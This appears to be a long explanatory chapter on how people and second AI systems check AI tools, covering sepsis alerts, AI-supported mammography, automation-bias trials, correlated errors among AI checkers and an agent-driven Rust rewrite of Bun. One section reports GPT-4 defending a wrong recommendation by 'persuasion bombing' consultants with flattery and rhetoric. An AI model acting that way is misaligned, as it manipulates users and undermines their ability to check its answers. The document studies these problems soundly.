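The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. It ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because MetroHealth had fewer patients with sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

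The new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching about 42 per cent of the total.

A model that ranks patients well can still produce many false alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three hospitals near Boston without training it on local patients. When they judged each patient by their highest score, as most studies do, the model ranked 86 pairs in 100 correctly and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each hour of a stay for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it ranked only 62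 pairs in 100 correctly and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method seems closer to what nurses experience, because they get alerts hour by hour.

These studies disagree about silencing repeat alerts, a common remedy. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing them for a while after the first alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model performed hardly better than chance, probably because an early false alarm often suppressed a later true one. A hospital that plans to silence alerts should test the model with silencing switched on.

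None of this shows whether the alerts save lives. Epic has said that sepsis deaths fell by 22 per cent at one health system after it adopted the model. Dutta and colleagues found only one published study that suggested better outcomes, which compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Such comparisons can mislead because alerts can change which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients in a year and 20 die. Alerts make the staff more watchful, so the next year they also record 50 mild cases that they would previously have called something else. If 20 patients die again, the death rate falls from 20 to 13 per cent without the alerts having saved anyone.

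### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) avoided this problem by assigning women at random. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned half of 105,934 women to this standard double reading and half to reading with AI support.

The AI was Transpara, a commercial neural network that scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. At least one radiologist therefore read every scan, and the AI was used mainly to select which scans got a second reading.

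That decision could do harm if the AI gave a low score to a scan with a cancer that only the second radiologist would have spotted. Nobody could check this on the day, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one.

The final count comes from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The first line of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

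| Per 1,000 women | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | about 8.0 | about 6.8 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, close to the 50 per cent it would have fallen if each scan had been read only once. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so finding the additional cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

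News reports overstated the findings on interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* stated that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent. About 82 women had interval cancers with AI support, against 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they narrowly succeeded.

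The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 1.2 per 1,000 with no matching reduction so far. Some of these would presumably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused trouble, in which case treatment was unnecessary. The European panel thinks the gain is mostly real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That seems likely, but the next round of screening would give better evidence, since the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the AI mostly found them early.

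### What MASAI leaves open

The trial took place in one country, and results might differ in a population with different ages, breast density or scanning equipment. It also tested only one product, so it provides little evidence of how a rival would perform. Even if the rival also scores scans from 1 to 10, it may give low scores to different cancers.

The MASAI results also apply to only one way of using the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes another study, in which two radiologists read every scan and the AI served as a third reader. Used this way, the AI can find cancers, but the radiologists have just as many scans to read. MASAI did not test what would happen if no radiologist looked at the low-scoring scans, though a health service short of radiologists might be tempted to try this.

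The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the company has since released version 2.1. Nobody yet knows whether AI support prevents deaths from breast cancer. Fewer aggressive interval cancers would be an encouraging sign, and the AI group did have fewer, but the researchers reported those counts only descriptively. Showing a difference in deaths would take many more years and probably many more women.

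### The tool and its realistic alternative

The rule for when a check is worth its cost, which suited lawyers and their citations, is no help when nobody can check the single case. The choice is then between the tool and whatever people would do without it. Let *e*₁ be the rate of harmful errors when people work with the tool and *e*₂ the rate under the alternative. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the cost per case of each, and *L* the loss from an error. The tool is the better choice when

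*c*₁ + *e*₁*L* < *c*₂ + *e*₂*L*

The tool's error rate has to be compared with that of the alternative. Screening with AI support missed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women, while screening by two radiologists missed 1.76. AI support also took less of the radiologists' time, so it is the better choice on this formula for any value of *L*, as long as its true error rate is no higher.

At the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, AI support would cause about 0.3 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women and save about 880 readings, or one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 readings saved. Some programmes would refuse that trade-off, but one with so few radiologists that women wait months for their results might accept it, because delay also harms patients.

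The error rate *e*₁ has to describe what happens to patients when staff use the tool, which can't be worked out from the software's accuracy alone. The original sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent, so using it in place of doctors would be disastrous. It could still be useful to doctors who didn't take the absence of an alert as reassurance. To find out whether it was, a hospital would have to compare wards that had the alerts with similar wards that didn't.

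An AI system also has to be compared with the alternative that is actually available. In MASAI, that was reading by two trained radiologists, which set a high standard. A country where one radiologist reads each scan would save no radiologist time by adopting the Swedish rule, and a region with no radiologists would have to compare the AI with no screening.

### A readable formula and an unreadable network

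Critics complained that the sepsis model was secret. Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and all its inputs. If so, the sepsis model was more transparent than Transpara, whose network doesn't let anyone see why it produces a given result. Yet the radiologists in Sweden now have much better grounds for relying on their tool. They know the outcomes for some 53,000 women whose scans it analyzed and 53,000 others whose scans it didn't. Computational reliabilism requires this kind of evidence from outside the algorithm, and radiologists can use it without understanding neural networks.

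The sepsis model's history supports the same conclusion, since the second version is harder to follow than the first but works better. Hospitals need only the model's scores and their own patients' records to validate it. Several have now done so for the second version, although a 2021 editorial on the Michigan study, quoted in Fierce Healthcare, had warned that more complex models might present "insurmountable barriers" to local validation.

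Seeing the formula could still have helped. A doctor who noticed antibiotics among the inputs might have suspected that the scores followed treatment instead of preceding it. But she would have needed a test like Kamran and colleagues' to find out how much this mattered.

A nurse who responded to a sepsis alert in 2019 by examining the patient acted reasonably, because the examination took little effort and might have saved a life. She had no means of testing the model, but her hospital could have tested it by running it for a few months with the scores hidden from staff, then comparing the scores with what happened to the patients. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Dutta and colleagues work, did this with the second version in 2024 before deciding whether to use it. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 per cent of sepsis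 cases, but only 11 per cent of its alerts were correct.

Hospitals that switched on the original model without such a test relied on the supplier's figures when they could have had their own. Large academic centres have less excuse for this than small hospitals with no data scientists, which could reasonably have looked to a larger hospital nearby for guidance. Epic could have helped them all by publishing how it defined sepsis in its tests.

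### Monitoring after adoption

Even a well-tested model can get worse when the patients it is used on change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting far too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). The nurses' complaints served as a form of monitoring, but they would not have revealed a model that had begun to miss cases without giving extra alerts.

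Wong and colleagues' 2026 study is a good current example of monitoring because its data come from the period just after each health system switched to the second version. The old version kept calculating scores that staff couldn't see, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

They also had to consider that a model's alerts can change the outcomes used to judge it, a problem for any model in use. Under their definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so the patient may count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. But if an alert leads to treatment so early that the patient's organs are never affected, it counts as false even though it was useful. The researchers found no significant change in the rate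 of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the first effect was small.

Monitoring is slower in breast screening. At MASAI's rate of interval cancers, a programme that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 31 among them, and chance alone could move that number up or down by about 11. If the AI got worse and interval cancers rose by a fifth, the programme would see about 37, which is within that range. It would also have to wait two years for the complete count, and by then the supplier might have replaced the software. Several programmes would have to pool their figures to detect a change of that size.

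They can test a new version much faster on stored scans from women whose later health they know. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the version used in MASAI with version 2.1 in this way. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers, the ones screening had missed. On this evidence the update probably wouldn't send more cancers to a single reader, though stored scans can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

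## Experiments on whether people or a second AI catch the errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when an AI's rating is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to rely on them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

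| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists had the scan in front of them and knew how to read it. Experience made almost no difference when the rating was right, but when it was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists misjudged the scan more than half the time. No hospital would buy a system that misjudged 12 scans in 40, so the experiment can't predict how many cancers a real programme would miss. But it suggests that a wrong rating can make skilled radiologists much less accurate, even when they are supposed to catch the error.

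Providers who tell users to check assume that people who check will find the errors. Psychologists had reason to doubt this long before language models. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students with the aid noticed it 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without (a miss was called an error of omission). When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, the students with the aid followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it (an error of commission).

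Unlike the Therac-25's operators, who had no reliable gauge, these students had a perfect one and often didn't use it. This is overreliance, which means accepting a tool's results more often than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists also call it automation bias.

### Doctors with wrong answers from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training prevents automation bias. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in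 the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered the flawed advice. They listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the flawed-advice group. These averages understate the harm from the errors, because half of the flawed-advice group's cases contained no planted error. If that group did as well on those cases as the other physicians did, it listed the right diagnosis first in only about 62 per cent of the cases with errors. Using the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

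The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little, only that 20 hours of training were not enough. Students may not do much better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot, and did not reliably tell its helpful influence from its harmful one.

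Experiments with planted errors also leave doubt about whether people would catch the errors a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system like the lawyers' research tools, which answers from dermatology guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own.

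The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent when they used the system, and only one physician did worse with it. The interesting cases are those where the physician and the system disagreed and one was right.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
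| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and its sources plainly didn't support it, the physicians almost always kept their own answers. When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think this happened because a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

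Those 15 decisions are hard to criticise. A physician who reads the cited passage and thinks it supports the answer has followed the providers' terms and used a flawed tool correctly. But the numbers are small, and the study can't prove that the citations caused the switch. A physician who was unsure of her own answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind.

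### Checking as work

A simple explanation for why people skip checks is that checking takes effort, and people spend effort where they expect it to be worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) developed this account with five experiments on 731 people. Participants solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They could accept the suggestion or trace the route themselves, which is tedious in a large maze.

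The researchers then varied how much work it took to check the AI's suggestions. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's proposed route was highlighted, because checking whether a marked path runs into a wall is much quicker than finding a path. In easy mazes, highlighting made no difference, because people could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check the highlighted route. Explanations that took a lot of work to follow didn't help much. People also checked more when a right answer earned them a larger bonus.

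This is the lawyer's calculation of whether to look up a citation, but measured in attention instead of money. It predicts that people will check less as a tool improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. It also predicts less checking when someone else bears the loss. A March 2026 paper on service workers, mentioned in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, fits the second prediction. The workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

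Users can also easily misjudge the odds of failure. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when a run of satisfactory results raises people's reliance faster than the evidence warrants. If severe failures are rare, most users will never encounter one that would correct their overreliance.

The effort of checking can't fully explain why people miss errors, however. Chanda's physicians had to read and rate the passages before they could go on, so they had already done most of the work of checking when they accepted the wrong answers. Dratsch's radiologists had to look at every scan anyway. In both experiments, the suggestion seems to have changed how people interpreted the evidence. Making checks easier helps people who would otherwise not look, but it won't do much for people who look and see what the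 machine has led them to expect.

### Asking the AI to defend its answer

Many people check a chatbot's answer by questioning the chatbot, which takes almost no effort. "GenAI as a Power Persuader", by Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and others, suggests that this can make matters worse. Walsh describes the study for MIT Sloan in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when 72 consultants tried to validate the results. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the total number of consultants at 244, which presumably includes those who never challenged the model.

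When consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics supporting its first recommendation. When they pressed harder, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies combined claims of credibility, more argument and friendlier language, and the exchange began to resemble a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

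Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. If it doesn't, a model that sticks to its recommendation is only doing what a business student might do in front of a sceptical professor. The first objection is fair, since later models may give way more readily, or too readily. The second is weaker, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues used what appears to be the same task in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) and designed it to have one right answer that GPT-4 tended to miss. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

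The study is better evidence of what the consultants encountered than of how often they gave in. However often they did, a model's defence of its own answer is not an independent check, even if it contains many figures. Kellogg and her colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat window.

### Changes that helped and changes that did not

Designers most often try to help people catch an AI's errors by having the AI explain its answers, but this has a poor record. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation contest at MIT. Some had no AI, some saw only its verdict to pass or reject, and some saw the verdict with written reasons. The reasons made the verdict more persuasive but did not make the evaluators more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study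 by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reviews several such studies and offers a way to reconcile them with the maze experiments. Explanations tend to make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People are better at telling the two apart when they have something they can test, such as a source they can open or an inconsistency they can notice. They can check a highlighted route through a maze by looking for walls across it, but they usually have no similar way to check a fluent paragraph about why a start-up deserves to pass.

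Sources fit the pattern only in part. They helped Chanda's physicians when the passages were plainly irrelevant, but did harm when the passages were closely related but insufficient to support the answer. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI is one of the main barriers to user success*, a guide for product designers, warns that simply including sources can make users trust an output more. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. That would help if the indicator were reliable, but a language model would probably have to produce it, so someone would have to check it too.

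Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of forcing people to think, with 199 participants making decisions about the nutrients in meals. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did. Participants liked them least, which may be why few products use them.

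Results with doctors have been less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared 70 American clinicians who gave their own diagnosis either before or after seeing the analysis of a version of GPT-4, which listed where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher.

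This doesn't refute the idea, because the AI in the trial was usually right, and people who rely on an adviser that is right about 90 per cent of the time will score well. An experiment that planted errors and varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice would settle the matter. Chanda's physicians all wrote down their own answers first, yet 17 of the 48 who were right when CORA was wrong still abandoned them, so answering first is at best partial protection.

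The most promising result comes from warnings about individual recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a score and a red, amber or green light based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

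The trial tested both cues together, so its results can't show which one caused the effect. The light seems more likely, because a physician needs to know which cases to recheck, and a general accuracy figure only helps her judge how suspicious to be on average.

### When the checker is another AI

The warning light relied on other models to detect ChatGPT's errors. How well this approach can work depends on whether different models fail on the same questions.

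If a tool errs in 2 per cent of cases and a second system checks every result, the share of all results that are wrong and go undetected is 2 per cent multiplied by the share of the tool's errors that the checker misses.

| Checker | Share of errors missed | Wrong results that get through | In 100,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 2,000 |
| Mostly fails on different cases | 10% | 0.2% | 200 |
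| Often fails on the same cases | 60% | 1.2% | 1,200 |

The two checkers could have the same overall accuracy, but they differ in how many of the tool's 2,000 wrong results they catch. One can learn almost nothing about this from a checker's score on an ordinary test.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 language models made the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models agreed more often when wrong if they shared a developer or underlying architecture, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore be a poor way to get an independent check.

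This 60 per cent covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it differs from the 60 per cent in the table. A checker may well be right where the tool was wrong. If the checker is wrong on half of the tool's errors and makes the same mistake as the tool in 60 per cent of those, it misses 30 per cent of the tool's errors, which leaves undetected errors in 0.6 per cent of all results. On the tool's other errors the two models disagree, which at least warns the user that one of them is wrong.

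A more recent test suggests that the overlap can be much greater in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on questions about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Agreement among several chatbots on a question of Colombian law is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

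Some pairs of models do much better than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. On a set of difficult science questions, the figure ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent across four pairs. A firm that wants a second AI as a checker should therefore collect a few hundred known errors that the first system made on the firm's own kind of work, and count how many the second one misses.

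Those errors have to be ones the first system made by itself. The trial with the warning light is weak on this point because the researchers wrote the errors, and the other models had no particular tendency to share them. The light would probably show green more often than it should on ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the physicians might then be worse off than with no light.

The checker should also work without seeing the first answer. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett's trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3 per cent when the AI went first. The likely reason is that the clinician's notes were already in the conversation. An AI that repeats a doctor's opinion in this way makes her more confident in that opinion without testing it.

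A person can be the last check after the second AI, and the same arithmetic applies. If the AI checker misses 30 per cent of the errors and the person misses 40 per cent of what is left, 0.24 per cent of results are wrong at the end (2% × 0.3 × 0.4). But suppose the person relaxes because a checker has already approved the result, and misses 80 per cent. Then 0.48 per cent are wrong, twice as many. The errors that reach her are also the ones that fooled two systems, so they are probably harder to spot than average. (Programmers who review generated code are in the same position.)

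False alarms matter too. If the checker catches 90 per cent of the errors but flags 5 per cent of the correct results, then 100,000 results containing 2,000 errors will produce 1,800 true alarms and 4,900 false ones. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in nearly three out of four flagged results may soon treat the flags as the nurses treated sepsis alerts.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make errors by rejecting correct AI answers, and in some experiments this is a bigger problem than overreliance. In Chanda's study, physicians whose own answer was wrong rejected a correct one from CORA 61 times, while physicians whose own answer was right switched to an incorrect one from CORA 17 times. If they had always adopted CORA's answer, they would have been right in 87.5 per cent of decisions instead of 82.6.

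An earlier trial, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the same loss. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 without a physician scored 92 per cent. Everett and colleagues used the same cases, and physicians clearly improved with their version, which showed the physician's and the AI's opinions side by side, but they still didn't outperform the AI alone.

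Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

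The likely explanation is that someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, while hardly anyone can tell a fake review from a real one, so people judging reviews overrule the AI more or less at random. A human check adds accuracy only if the person overrules the tool more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Telling users to be more suspicious of everything does not achieve this, because it saves some of the 17 answers at the risk of adding to the 61.

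These results mean that a hospital can't assume a doctor's signature makes the AI's advice safer. They don't necessarily mean that hospitals should remove the physician wherever the AI scores higher, because the scores come from written cases with known answers. On a ward, a doctor also decides what goes into the description that the AI receives.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

People who know birds learned to recognise them by practice, and a tool that recognises birds for them may take that practice away. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. After the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, they did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations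 done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Before using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, working without the AI again, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so beginners might lose more skill or never acquire it.

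The comparison has a serious weakness because nobody randomly assigned patients or doctors to the two periods. The centres were much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations against 795, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The patients may also have differed. Even with the AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first. Since the AI is meant to raise detection, something other than lost skill probably accounts for part of the drop.

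A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for a year, then have both groups work without it and compare what they find. Until then, a clinic could set aside a few AI-free days a month and track its detection rate on those days. The doctors would stay in practice, and the clinic would learn how many growths they would catch if the AI missed them.

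## Software and proofs too long for anyone to read

The doctors in those experiments could at least look at all the evidence behind a wrong answer, but some work is too long for anyone to read. In May 2026 a programmer accepted more than a million lines of code that AI agents had written in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, which is quick for careful review, he would have needed about a year of full-time work to read it once. Mathematicians have had this problem since 1976, when two announced a proof that depended on more than a thousand hours of computing. In both fields people now leave much of the checking to machines, and how far they can rely on the result depends on what the machines checked.

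### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner created it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code, an agent that writes software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running an unreleased Claude model translated Bun into the programming language Rust. He works for Anthropic, so his account is partly an advertisement for its product, but he is unusually frank about what went wrong.

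Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig programmers have to write the code that releases each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. A program may crash if it releases memory too early, and it gradually uses up the computer's memory if it never releases it. Bun kept having both kinds of bug. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it.

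Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. The agents took these steps:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down in a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents did not see the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
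3. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 agents fixed at the same time.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Sumner accepted the translation when it passed the tests. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system they compared Bun's behaviour with the expected result 1,386,826 times. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried some commands by hand and merged the code on 14 May.

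He read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original, but spent much of his effort checking that the reviewing agents caught discrepancies. They did find real mistakes, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible. The new code had a library close a data channel a moment later but freed the channel's memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory. However, the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, and copies of a model tend to miss the same faults. The tests were a more independent check because their expected results did not come from the translation.

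### Nineteen faults that passed the tests

By 8 July Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked before a change and fail after it) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently.

Zig's "assert" command checks that something is true, and it runs in every copy of the program. The agents replaced it with a Rust command that runs only in the copies developers use for debugging, because the compiler deletes it from the copies users get. This is usually harmless, but in one place the command also added a file to the list of things to refresh when a programmer edits a web page. As a result, refreshing worked in the developers' copies but failed for users in certain cases.

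Another fault came from a placeholder that was never replaced. The agents wrote 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later step would supply the proper value. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun would have worked normally on a project with 200,000 such names but crashed on one with 300,000. Some real projects were that large, but evidently no test used that many names.

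In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should expect Bun's tests to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust if they had missed so many in the Zig version. Kelley is not a neutral judge, since he created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but his question is a good one.

Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the tests used to miss, and this time the tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner also read a good deal of the code, so "unreviewed" is too strong. But Kelley is right about behaviour that no test examined. Passing the tests was no evidence that the agents had preserved it, and all 19 regressions got through this way.

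Ordinary users received the Rust version on 20 August in Bun 1.4.0. Two weeks later, the release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), listed at least 14 more regressions. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out early, and some downloads were missing their last part. These regressions don't give an error rate for the translation, because 1.4.0 contained many other changes and the notes don't show whether the translation or those changes caused the faults.

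Sumner reduced the risk of his decision by merging the code into a development version three months before the full release, and anyone who had trouble could stay on the old version. The software company Prisma had a better reason to switch than Bun's own tests. It had found faults in the Zig version that mattered to its business, such as a memory leak, and could test the Rust version in the same situations. By Sumner's account, the Rust version handled them without trouble.

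Users of Claude Code had less choice, because Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside it on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy on his computer. Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed the change. That is decent evidence against frequent crashes, but users can miss rare errors, as about a million people did when they used flawed Pentiums.

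### More code and less reading

Many programmers now accept AI-written code faster than their colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of software changes each engineer completed. A colleague normally reviews each change before it goes into the software.

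| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

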